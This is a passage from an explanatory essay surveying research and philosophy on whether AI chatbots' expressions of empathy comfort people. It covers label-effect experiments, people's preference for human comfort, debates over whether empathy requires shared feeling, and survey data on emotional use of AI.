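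The good scores for understanding also need some caution, because no human took part in these conversations. A simulated patient can't feel misunderstood and quietly give up. The judge is also a language model, and may reward the phrases that language models learn to produce. *TherapyGym* tests how closely AI judges' ratings match human ones, but even perfect agreement with human observers wouldn't show whether a patient felt understood.

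Other recent work fills some of these gaps. *HEART* (2026) assesses people and language models on the same benchmark of emotional support dialogue, which avoids comparing a chatbot's best paragraph with a doctor's quickest one. It cites Sense-7, a dataset built to measure how empathic *users* find an AI over sustained conversations. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, covers psychological safety as well as empathy. A chatbot could score well on every empathy scale described here and still agree with the dog owner that they killed their dog by calling the vet too late.

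## Does it matter to people that the comfort comes from a machine?

Most of the raters who preferred chatbots' replies to doctors' didn't know which were which, whereas the dog owner normally knows whether a friend or a chatbot replied. In many experiments, people find the same words somewhat less empathic when they think a machine wrote them, and they choose comfort from a person more often than not when given the choice. But both tendencies are fairly modest, and in some experiments, labeling the words as a machine's made no measurable difference.

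### Separating the writer from the label

If people feel less comforted by an AI's reply than by a person's, the reason could be the wording or knowing that an AI wrote it. To separate the two, researchers give some participants an AI-written reply and others a human-written one. Within each group, they tell some participants the truth about who wrote the reply and lie to the rest.

Ruben and colleagues did this with the answers from the Reddit study. Each participant imagined being the patient and rated one answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

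| Who wrote the answer | Participants thought a doctor wrote it | Participants thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Answers written by the chatbot scored about one point higher than those written by doctors, whichever label they carried. Believing that a chatbot had written an answer lowered its score by 0.35 points if a chatbot had written it and by 0.25 if a doctor had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This label effect also applied to trust, which fell by 0.36 points for both kinds of answer.

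With honest labels, the chatbot still outscored the doctors by 3.30 to 2.58, but the doctors' hurried answers were easy to beat. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, compared more evenly matched replies. Participants recorded a description of a complex situation in their own lives, such as losing a job or wondering whether to send a son to live with his father. Either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply, and the researchers kept the two kinds similar in length. Then 456 of the original participants read and rated the reply to their own story, with a true or false label saying whether a human or an AI wrote it.

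A university course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reruns the analysis on the published data. On a seven-point scale of how heard people felt, AI-written replies averaged 5.74, which was 0.57 points higher than the 5.17 for human-written ones. Replies labeled as AI averaged 5.13, which was 0.68 points lower than the 5.81 for those labeled as human. The two effects "essentially cancel each other out", Wakslak says in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, from USC Marshall School of Business, so people who knew that a chatbot had answered them felt about as heard as people who knew that a stranger had.

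The label lowered people's opinion of the responder more than of the reply itself. It lowered their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by 0.32 points, their sense that the responder understood them by 0.70, and their connection to the responder by 0.93.

The penalty also depended on what people thought of the technology. Among people who were neutral about Bing Chat, the AI label lowered ratings of feeling heard by 0.90 points. The penalty shrank by 0.41 with each more favourable point on the attitude scale, which ran from −3 to 3, so it had almost vanished at two points above neutral.

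### How strong is the label effect?

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. (Rubin's group is different from Ruben's.) People described an emotional experience and received a reply. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. In the first study, everyone waited 60 seconds, supposedly while the other participant wrote a reply or the AI generated one.

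People found the replies more empathic when they were labeled as human, with an effect size of 0.34. By the formula used for the health-care studies, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, the replies labeled as human also left people feeling more comforted, validated and understood, and less disturbed or annoyed. Participants rated the replies as empathic under both labels, so that headline is too strong. Rubin and colleagues found the same effect of the label with longer and shorter replies, different delays and different language models.

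The result also held up in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Dora Zhao, 2025), an independent class project in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies instead of GPT-4. Zhao recruited 348 people and kept 272 after excluding those who failed an attention check or whose exchange had gone wrong. In one failed exchange, a participant gave "Asking about natal charts" as their emotional experience, and the model explained what natal charts are. The effect size was 0.47, somewhat larger than in the original study.

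Other experiments found a smaller effect or none. Festor and colleagues had people judge advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, half of it written by GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any rating. But 288 of the original 931 participants were excluded because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions, so the label may not have made much of an impression on the others either. In a second experiment, with 500 participants, the researchers repeated the label on every page with a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality and of one component of empathy. Festor and colleagues used a strict threshold for significance, and most of the differences that missed it pointed in the same direction, so their results are better evidence that the label effect can be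 small than that it doesn't exist.

The result of *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026) is harder to explain. The researchers showed 307 people a dating profile with ten answers, all written by a language model, to the kind of personal questions psychologists use to make strangers feel close. Whether participants thought the potential partner was a human or an AI made no significant difference to how close they felt or how interested they were. Their closeness and interest depended instead on how good and how human-like the answers seemed. Zhao calculates that a study needs about 137 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Rubin's first one, so Szczuka's study would probably have detected one that large if its participants were evenly divided.

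One possible reason is that nobody in the dating study was being comforted. The participants read someone else's answers and hadn't confided anything, so they had less reason to care whether the writer cared about them. The same goes for Festor's participants, who read advice meant for other people. But this doesn't explain why the label affected Ruben's participants, who only imagined being patients. It also doesn't explain an experiment cited by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, in which people disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation and benefited whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. The label may matter less once a conversation is under way and people have more to go on, but this is a guess, because nearly all the evidence for the label effect comes from single replies.

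### Which kinds of empathy do people credit a machine with?

In some of their studies, Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding a person's feelings (cognitive empathy), sharing them (affective empathy) or caring about the person (empathic concern, which they call motivational empathy). Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies emphasising sharing or caring seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them. This belief made almost no difference to how empathic the replies emphasising understanding seemed.

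For the dog owner, this means that "fourteen years is most of your adult life" could be about as comforting from a chatbot as from a person. "My heart breaks for you" would lose more of its effect, because it describes the speaker's feelings and the owner may doubt that a chatbot has any.

Zhao found the same pattern by asking people to rate all three components of one reply. The label clearly lowered the ratings for sharing and caring, while the drop for understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. (Rubin's first study hadn't shown this difference between the components, though a later one did.)

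Festor's second experiment produced a similar result for sharing but a different one for caring. The AI label reduced ratings of emotional empathy (sharing) from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5, but had no significant effect on cognitive empathy (understanding) or motivational empathy (caring). The actual writer affected the other two ratings: people rated GPT-4's advice higher than human advice for understanding and caring, and about the same for sharing. The results on caring may differ because of the questions. Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed "motivated to engage empathetically with the advisee", which a reader can judge from the tone of the text. Someone who has just described their own trouble is more likely to wonder whether anyone actually cares about them.

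People don't firmly rule out that a machine shares their feelings, though. In Festor's first experiment, participants rated how much the writer of a piece of advice seemed to have experienced emotions or situations like the advisee's. Advice that was written by GPT-4 and labeled as such still averaged 3.23, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Some participants may have been rating the text rather than the software.

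*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined how cognitive and affective empathy each affect people who know they are talking to a chatbot. In the study, 57 people, most of them young, talked to versions of Gemini 2.0 instructed to express low, medium or high levels of each kind of empathy, about subjects ranging from biology to their relationships. Going from low to medium cognitive empathy raised ratings of trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale and ratings of usefulness by three-quarters of a point. More affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human and more similar to the user, but it didn't make people trust it more or find it more useful. High levels of either kind added little beyond medium ones. These users seem to have relied on the chatbot more when it showed understanding, without taking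 its expressions of feeling as a reason to do so.

Across these studies, people readily credit a machine with understanding but are more doubtful that it shares their feelings. The evidence is mixed on whether they think it cares.

### What people choose

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who or what would reply. Outside the laboratory, the dog owner decides whether to message a friend or open a chatbot, so even a chatbot that replies well can't help people who never use it.

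Rubin and colleagues let some participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Many chose to wait, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some chose to wait days or weeks. Those who waited expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

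Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht studied such choices in most detail in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). In their first study, participants read 20 short descriptions of suffering and imagined themselves in each situation. In one, they went to tell their father at last how much they cared about him, and found an ambulance outside and their father dead. After each description, participants picked one of two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", received a reply from that source, and rated it. The labels were always true. Five research assistants wrote the human replies, 40 each, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the others.

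The second study repeated this with students. The third used the situations and replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments, including the crisis responders' replies. The table gives the results. The ratings use a seven-point scale for how empathic the replies were, except in Study 1, where they average the answers to six questions about the reply and its effect on the reader.

| Study | Participants | Situations | Human deck chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
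|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults | Their own | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In every study, people chose the human source more often than chance, but they rated the AI's replies higher and felt more heard by the AI. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. In the third study, better human replies narrowed the AI's lead. The preference for the human source was also strongest in that study, which may mean that participants noticed the improvement.

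The fourth study matters most because it used situations from participants' own lives instead of asking them to imagine a father's death. Participants described six situations, three good and three bad, for which they would appreciate an empathetic response, and said whether they would rather hear from a human or an AI about each. They knew they would later receive real replies to two of them from the sources they had chosen. ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and a different online participant wrote each human one. When 140 participants came back to read their replies, the results were much the same as before.

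Individual preferences varied a lot around the average. In the fourth study, 48% of participants chose the human for most of their situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and 26% split evenly. Cameron says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people who used AI more often weren't more willing to choose its empathy.

The preference for humans may be stronger than 58% suggests. Someone with 20 choices and nothing to lose will probably try both decks out of curiosity, which pulls the figure towards 50%. Rubin's participants gave up an immediate reply to get a human one, so their choices are better evidence of how much a human reply mattered to them.

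The ratings have a different weakness, because people rated only the replies they had chosen. In the fourth study, the human and AI replies being compared therefore responded to different situations. If participants kept their most painful troubles for a human, even a good human reply might have seemed inadequate. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning replies at random, and they found that human and AI replies tied when both were labelled honestly. Wenger also asked only for positive judgements, and USC Marshall School of Business reports that Yin's participants felt some unease on learning that an AI had replied. It is therefore safer to say that people prefer human comfort even when the AI's words are at least as good.

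### Why choose a person but rate the machine higher?

The two results are compatible because people choose according to who replies, but their ratings mostly reflect the text. Someone can prefer to hear from a person and still rate a machine's reply higher.

Independent raters in Yin's follow-up study found that the AI kept to emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions, which do less to make someone feel heard. This helps explain the AI's high ratings. The psychologist Mark Thornton compares a language model to the average of many people's guesses, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual guesses. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he argues that training a model on millions of people's attempts at comfort similarly removes their "sharp edges". On this view, people who like the AI's reply are responding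 to a blend of human empathy.

One explanation for the preference for people is effort. The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of the Rubin studies, argues that empathy takes effort, and that by making this effort people show that the other person matters to them. An AI makes no such effort. Wenger and colleagues tested part of this by asking participants how much effort they thought the responder had put in. In Study 2, effort seemed to count for more when it came from a person. Each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 for AI replies.

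But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort. If they were choosing the source that seemed to try harder, they should have chosen the AI. They may have judged how hard a person would have had to work to write the same reply. Or people may see effort in any reply they like. Effort therefore helps to explain the ratings better than it explains the choices.

Another explanation is that people want someone who really feels with them. This fits the reasons Rubin's participants gave for waiting and the larger label effect on replies about sharing and caring. In Wenger's studies, AI replies also did not consistently feel more authentic than the best human replies or make people feel more connected to the responder. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes users of a chatbot for coping with stress who disagree about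 how much this matters. One called its "mimicking empathy" annoying. Another recognised it as a machine but still credited it with "trying to be understanding".

People may also value that somebody chose to give them limited time. A chatbot's attention is available to everyone at once, so getting it doesn't single anyone out. The strongest evidence is that some of Rubin's participants chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply, so the quality of a reply can't explain their choice.

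The humans in these experiments, however, were strangers taking part in a study, and the participants would never meet them. The psychologist Desmond Ong points out that empathy between people also builds relationships they can rely on later, which a single anonymous reply can't do. Participants may have carried over an expectation from everyday life, where comfort usually comes from someone they know. If so, the studies probably underestimate how much people prefer a friend. Cameron suggests he might accept worse empathy from someone he knew really well. Researchers could test the value of limited time more directly by telling some participants that the reader had picked their story out of a hundred, and others that a computer had assigned the story to the reader. If being chosen matters, people should wait longer for the reader who picked them.

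Finally, the preference may have little to do with empathy. People are often reluctant to take advice from algorithms on many subjects, and Wenger and colleagues accept that their result could be part of this broader aversion. The drop in trust in Ruben's experiment and the near absence of a penalty among people who liked Bing Chat both support this idea. But a general aversion should also make replies that show understanding seem worse, and in Rubin's studies it hardly did. Most likely, some people distrust AI in general, and many more doubt that it can share their feelings or care about them. None of these experiments can show whether people are right to want those things from whoever comforts them.

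### When a person may have had help

The label effect can also extend to messages that readers believe came from a person. Rubin and colleagues asked participants who thought a human had replied how much they thought an AI had helped. The more help they suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply, even though nobody had suggested that AI was involved. The suspicion may have made the reply seem less empathic, or people who found the reply hollow may have concluded that an AI had helped.

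In Zhao's replication, the link was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Her sample may have been too small to detect it, or, as she suggests, people may be getting used to others writing with AI. A medical study that Festor and colleagues cite is better evidence that the belief itself has an effect. Participants were less willing to follow advice when they believed an AI had produced even part of it.

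Cameron thinks that someone too tired to write another condolence message could use AI as a guide. The message might well be better. But in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume AI wrote them all. A friend who sends the dog owner a flawless paragraph about grief could then get less credit than one who writes "oh no, not Biscuit".

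## Is empathy without feeling still empathy?

A dog owner who doubts that a chatbot's heart can break for them may simply be right. The usual argument for this view is short:

1. To empathise with someone is to share what they feel.
2. Today's machines feel nothing.
3. So today's machines don't empathise.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the two premises. But even if a machine doesn't empathise, it could still do its owner good, and it could be dishonest while doing so.

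### Does empathy require a shared feeling?

A philosopher writing in The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* defends the first premise with criteria much like Singer's, which a machine without feelings can't meet. The philosopher adds that the emotion must suit the other person's situation better than the empathiser's own. (Two parents who are delighted by their child's progress aren't empathising with each other.)

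Chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) held a similar view. Almost all described chatbots' empathy as programmed imitation. Most thought the fundamental difference was that humans resonate with others and care about them, but they didn't dismiss every component of what the chatbots offered.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that people who say AI can't be empathic because it can't feel are applying a stronger standard than health care typically uses. A nurse meets the usual standard if she can tell a patient exactly what frightens him about tomorrow's operation, whether or not she shares his fear. According to *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), the requirement depends on the use. A care assistant may only need to be helpful, but patients in therapy or treatment for chronic illness may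 need to feel that someone truly cares for them.

The disagreement is about more than a word, so agreeing that chatbots have some cognitive empathy and no affective empathy would not end it. A weaker version of the first premise, that empathy requires *either* sharing a feeling or caring about the person, is harder to reject. The friend who calmly offers to come round after work may share little of the owner's grief, but most people would still call her empathic because she cares. To reject this version, a defender of chatbots has to argue that understanding alone is empathy, or that a machine without feelings can care.

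### Empathy as meeting another subject

The German philosopher Edith Stein gave a different account in a 1917 essay. According to *Human Empathy in the Face of Affective Robotics* (Tumminelli, 2025), she disagreed with Theodor Lipps, who thought that the distinction between one's own experience and the other person's disappears in empathy. Stein thought that people who empathise grasp an experience *as* the other person's.

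Stein described three stages of empathy. A visitor to the dog owner's house first sees the grief in the owner's face. The visitor then enters into the grief, turning with the owner towards the empty basket by the door. Finally, the visitor steps back and regards the grief as the owner's. By then the visitor knows that the owner is sad, and has also encountered a living body with its own point of view on the same hallway. Stein distinguished a living body from a merely material one.

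On this account, a machine could name every emotion correctly and still not empathise, because classifying an emotion isn't the same as encountering the person who feels it. Stein's view also avoids implying that the friend who cries hardest is the most empathic. But it describes empathy from the inside, so an outsider can test little of it. Tumminelli looks to mirror neurons for outside support, but researchers still disagree about what those cells do. The body may also matter less than he suggests. Max Scheler, another philosopher he discusses, held that people can experience someone's existence without knowing that person's body. Readers also empathise with people they know only from letters.

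Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, whose work on social robots Tumminelli summarises, think artificial empathy arises between a person and a robot designed to evoke emotion, rather than inside the robot. In their view, it isn't comparable to empathy between people, though it can stimulate people's own empathy.

### Do the machines feel nothing?

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Lim and Yalçin see the same problem in a robot that says it is sorry you had a bad day. The thought experiment is a good reason not to treat fitting answers as proof of understanding or feeling, but a weaker reason to think that no machine could have either. Critics have long replied that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's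 brain understands Chinese, even though the speaker does.

Language models have internal states, such as Claude's emotion vectors, that work somewhat like emotions. If an emotion were only a state with the right causes and effects, the second premise would be doubtful. But the researchers who found those vectors don't take them as evidence that Claude experiences anything.

Words like "experience", "distress" and "concern" can describe how a machine functions or what a person feels, and it is easy to mistake the first meaning for the second. When roboticists say that a robot "learns from its experiences", they mean that it finds patterns in data from its sensors, as Incao, Mazzola and colleagues explain in *Human Experience And Robotic Experience*. A person, by contrast, interprets what happens to them in light of their motives and past.

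Asking a machine whether it has feelings doesn't help much. A model that has learned from human writing can describe sadness movingly whether or not it feels any, and its developers can just as easily train it to deny having feelings.

*Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) remarks in passing that AI does not and cannot have empathy, but no one has established the "cannot". Still, doubts about the second premise support chatbot empathy less than they seem to. Under the philosopher's criteria, a model would have to feel something like the owner's grief, and feel it because of the owner, rather than just feel something while processing the message. Nobody has evidence of that. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* adds that no continuing subject waits for the user or misses them between messages, because the model generally computes nothing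 until new input arrives. A more defensible second premise would be that today's machines probably don't share anybody's feelings.

### What care in medicine requires

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that no amount of engineering will make AI empathic. They define clinical empathy as imagining, guided by emotion, what a particular moment is like for a patient, and credit it with three benefits.

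The first is a better medical history. A patient may start with a hint, such as saying anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back", and tell the rest only if the doctor seems to register how much it matters. The second is adherence. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, and that trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried by worrying news. The third is coping. Cancer patients who sensed empathy from their doctor when they discussed the diagnosis looked for treatment and support groups more actively.

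All three findings are about what patients sensed in human doctors. They can't separate the effect of a doctor's real concern from the effect of the patient's belief in it, or show that patients would hold back from a machine. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people often disclose more to virtual agents than to other people because they worry less about being judged. A member of the public quoted in *Cautious optimism* gives the same reason for not wanting to tell a human doctor certain things.

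Montemayor and colleagues mainly argue that AI lacks the attention of an agent who is motivated to help this particular patient. Their argument doesn't depend on these studies or on consciousness. They say that the recipient of empathy needs felt experience but the giver doesn't, and they would make the same objection to a conscious machine built from chips. They also reject "empathy*", their term for an imitation with equally good results, because a system with no intention of helping could only get things right by accident.

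"By accident" is too strong. A pocket calculator doesn't want to get sums right, but its answers aren't lucky. Claude's response to a message about painkillers depends on whether the dose is dangerous, and developers train such models to give helpful replies. The argument does support the narrower claim that a good reply from such a system is no evidence that anyone wants the patient to get better. It is less clear why a machine with a stable goal of helping couldn't have that motivation. Here Montemayor and colleagues appeal to biology, which will do little to persuade readers who don't already think that care requires a living body.

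*Why care resists coding* adds the requirement that someone be answerable for the care. A doctor who says "I'll ring you tomorrow" has to answer for it if she doesn't. The paper therefore objects mainly to AI that replaces people in dealing with patients, and much less to AI that supports clinicians who remain responsible for what they say.

### Empathy as something costly

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Anat Perry gives two reasons why comfort loses its value when people learn that an AI produced it. Tagesson and Stenseke, who disagree with her, quote both in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024). One is that this knowledge destroys people's sense that someone is sharing their pain or joy. The other is that "AI entails no emotional or time cost", so its empathy can't show that the recipient is especially important.

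Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, including Perry, explain the second reason in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024). People ration their empathy, so receiving it shows you something about what you mean to them, whereas a chatbot would respond to anyone else with the same enthusiasm.

Tagesson and Stenseke answer that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy, for example, is still valuable if the child doubts that it is genuine. That seems right, but by the same reasoning, a recipient's belief that they are cared for doesn't make the care real.

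They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug someone from another group. The people they hugged would hardly think the hugs less genuine because of what the huggers had learned, so scarcity can't be what makes empathy valuable. But a hug still takes time, and the person who gave it could have chosen not to.

Their most interesting suggestion is an algorithm tuned to one person, which would treat that person as more important than anyone else and show more empathy as the relationship deepened. This would reproduce the outward pattern of human favouritism, but only stored data would single the user out. As *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* explains, users of a companion product generally share one underlying model, and each has a separate history and settings that someone could edit, export or delete.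 Anyone else who loaded a copy of that data would get the same special treatment.

Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, argues that people value empathy partly for what it predicts. Someone who makes an effort to comfort you today will probably be there for you later. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) describes this as updating expectations about closeness and future commitment. Chatbots do offer some of this reliability, since they are more likely than most friends to answer late at night. But a chatbot can't help in person, such as by driving someone to the vet, and its maker can withdraw it.

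### Is it enough that the recipient benefits?

Inzlicht and colleagues ask what AI's *expressions* of empathy do for the people who receive them, and decline to debate whether AI has empathy. Members of the group, which includes Paul Bloom, have disagreed in the past about whether to be for or against empathy, but they agree that feeling understood and cared for can do people good. They also compare chatbots to fiction, since people can become engaged with a television character who doesn't exist. In *Artificial Empathy*, Nielsen states the purest form of this view, that how empathy is generated doesn't matter if AI and humans both have a positive effect on the recipient.

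Garriy Shteynberg and colleagues answered in 2024 that it does matter whether anyone cares. The philosopher in The Conversation offers respect as one reason. Giving a suffering person a machine instead of a listener assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody really listens, and so treats the person as a mere object. This objection is serious when a care home replaces its staff with chatbots to save money. It is much weaker when the dog owner opens a chatbot at two in the morning, because nobody else has decided what the owner's grief deserves.

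Another reason comes from a thought experiment Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked and make them believe the experiences were real. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they want some things to be true and not just to seem true. If the owner wants someone to care, *feeling* cared for doesn't give them that.

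Inzlicht's side could reply that people who know they are talking to a chatbot haven't lost touch with reality, as they would in Nozick's experience machine, and may at that moment want comfort more than they want to matter to anyone. Both sides can be right, because comfort and being cared about are different goods. A chatbot can comfort someone but probably can't care about them. The recipient-centred view is wrong only if it treats comfort as a full substitute for being cared about.

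### Is the warmth dishonest?

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, has long opposed machines that display emotions they don't have. Montemayor and colleagues quote her position that simulated emotion can't be emotion, even if simulated intelligence may be intelligence. They go further and call simulated empathy the opposite of empathy, because it triggers responses in the recipient's brain that make sense only if someone is in tune with the recipient.

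Inzlicht and colleagues accept part of the charge, calling it "dishonest and manipulative" to use empathic AI without telling people. Disclosure removes the most obvious lie, about who is writing, but a person with dementia may not understand the disclosure. Montemayor and colleagues think that comfort based on such a mistake fails to respect the patient even when it helps, and they would rather arrange supervised visits from real pets. Disclosure may also not change how people respond emotionally. According to the philosopher in The Conversation, people who are fully aware that a machine has no feelings still react to it as if it did.

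That reaction isn't necessarily deception, any more than a film deceives viewers who flinch at an oncoming train. It becomes a problem when a company exploits it, for example to get users to pay for a premium tier. A company can manipulate people this way without giving them any false beliefs, so no label will prevent it.

Users can also misunderstand what a chatbot is doing even when it is labeled "AI". Some companion chatbots send a good-morning message or ask how the user is. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* explains that a separate scheduling system triggers these messages by prompting the model to write a check-in when a timer goes off. A user could know that the message came from an AI and still believe that the AI had been thinking of them.

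Montemayor and colleagues object to the word "empathy" even when users are fully informed. They would accept something like a smart journal that gives people feedback on their emotions, as long as its makers called it that. They worry that underfunded health systems will use the warmer name to lower people's expectations of human care.

A chatbot that says "I'm sorry to hear that" may not be stating a falsehood, even though the sentence looks like a report of a feeling the chatbot doesn't have. Montemayor and colleagues also draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that first-person statements such as "My head aches" usually express a state, much as a wince does, instead of describing one. If "I'm sorry" works this way, the chatbot has expressed a feeling it doesn't have, but it hasn't made a false statement.

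Condolence is also a ritual. The philosopher J. L. Austin counted condoling among the acts people perform by speaking, and he thought someone who does it without sympathy is insincere but has still condoled. Call-centre staff routinely tell strangers they are sorry to hear about a broken boiler, and few callers take this to mean that the staff are upset.

"My heart breaks for you" and "I know what it's like to lose a dog" are harder to excuse, because they invite the owner to believe in a feeling or a past that the chatbot probably doesn't have. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues call a reply that seems to share an experience "untruthful", however eloquent it is. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used words of shared feeling while stating that it couldn't share feelings as humans do, and wondered how much such disclaimers matter. A simpler solution is to leave the claim out. "Fourteen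 years is a long time, and the house must feel very quiet" is about the owner, so it can be true whoever writes it.

### A nurse, a con artist and a machine

A nurse near the end of a double shift sits down beside a frightened patient, takes his hand and speaks to him gently. She feels only tiredness. If empathy means sharing a feeling, she has none, which seems harsh given her effort. Her case separates Perry's two arguments, since she doesn't share the patient's fear but does use energy she hardly has. Montemayor and colleagues could count her as empathic because she attends to him and wants to help.

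But if she is only working through a checklist, she is more like a machine. The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy* warns that constant pressure to do more in less time can turn human connection into just another task. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* sees chatbots' higher scores as a symptom of the same pressure.

A con artist understands his victim thoroughly and cares only about her savings. Any definition that requires only understanding people and telling them so would count him as empathic, which is good reason to think such definitions leave something out. Requiring effort wouldn't exclude him either, since he may have chosen her from hundreds of people and spent months on her. That effort is evidence that she matters to him, but not that he cares about her welfare. She may also feel wonderful until the money is gone, so the recipient-centred view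 has to include more than how people feel during the conversation.

A hypothetical machine has a lasting internal state that works like concern, but it has no experiences. It drops its other tasks when someone is in trouble and keeps helping when nobody is checking. For Stein, it couldn't meet another subject because it isn't a subject itself. Montemayor and colleagues would also refuse to call it empathic, but this case is awkward for them because they have already said that the giver of empathy needs no felt experience. If the functional state supplies the motivation, little separates the machine from the nurse except her living body.

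Today's chatbots are some way from this machine. An operator can make a chatbot seem cold to users by forbidding comforting language in a settings file, but a nurse whose manager tells her to be brisk may still worry about the patient.

| What empathy requires | Tired nurse | Con artist | Machine with functional concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the feeling | No | No | No |
| Understanding the feeling and saying so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
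| Attention motivated by wanting to help | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Costly, freely chosen effort | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it gives up |
| Benefit to the recipient | Probably | Not in the end | Possibly |

The third row best fits most people's judgement. It includes the nurse without requiring her to feel the patient's fear, and it excludes the con artist. Whether it includes the machine depends on whether something without experiences can want anything, which philosophers haven't settled.

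### How far does the comparison with psychopathy go?

When people compare AI to a psychopath, they have in mind someone roughly like the con artist. Montemayor and colleagues ask whether an AI that is good at cognitive empathy but incapable of emotional empathy would be "psychopathic", and Christov-Moore and colleagues base their case for vulnerable robots on a similar fear. The comparison is right in one respect, because a chatbot's kind words, like a psychopath's, don't show that other people's pain restrains what it does.

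The comparison with a psychopath is much less convincing as a prediction of harm, because a psychopath also has desires of his own. The philosopher in The Conversation points out that artificial systems get their purposes from their designers, who may want people to drive more calmly, work harder, buy a product or vote for a candidate. Someone who suspects a charming chatbot of manipulation should therefore look first at the motives of the company behind it, though training can also give a model tendencies that nobody at the company intended.

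If the danger came from machines' lack of feelings, giving them feelings might reduce it. But if it comes from what developers train a system to do, shared feelings would help only where they changed what the system was trained to do. A machine that suffered along with its users could still sell them things they didn't need.

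## Does empathic AI help people over time?

So many people now seek comfort from AI that even a small effect on their health or friendships would matter. Warm chatbots often make people feel better during or just after a conversation, but the longer trials have found little lasting benefit from the warmth itself. The best results so far come from a chatbot built to deliver therapy.

### Who turns to AI for support?

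For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and few used a companion chatbot.

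According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet use AI for emotional or social purposes. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people") (김, 2026) reports that half of these users say AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset. The article also describes a survey of 1,110 young Korean jobseekers, in which 31% said they turned first to a friend when they had a worry, 26% to AI and 18% to their family.

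People in distress are especially likely to turn to AI for support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of those in severe distress. People who confide in AI are therefore often unhappier to begin with, and researchers who simply compare them with everyone else may wrongly attribute that unhappiness to the chatbot.

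Emotional use is still a small share of what people do with general assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The paper's own data are consistent with both this figure and the surveys. About four in five of its 625 participants had used AI for social purposes at some point, but relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

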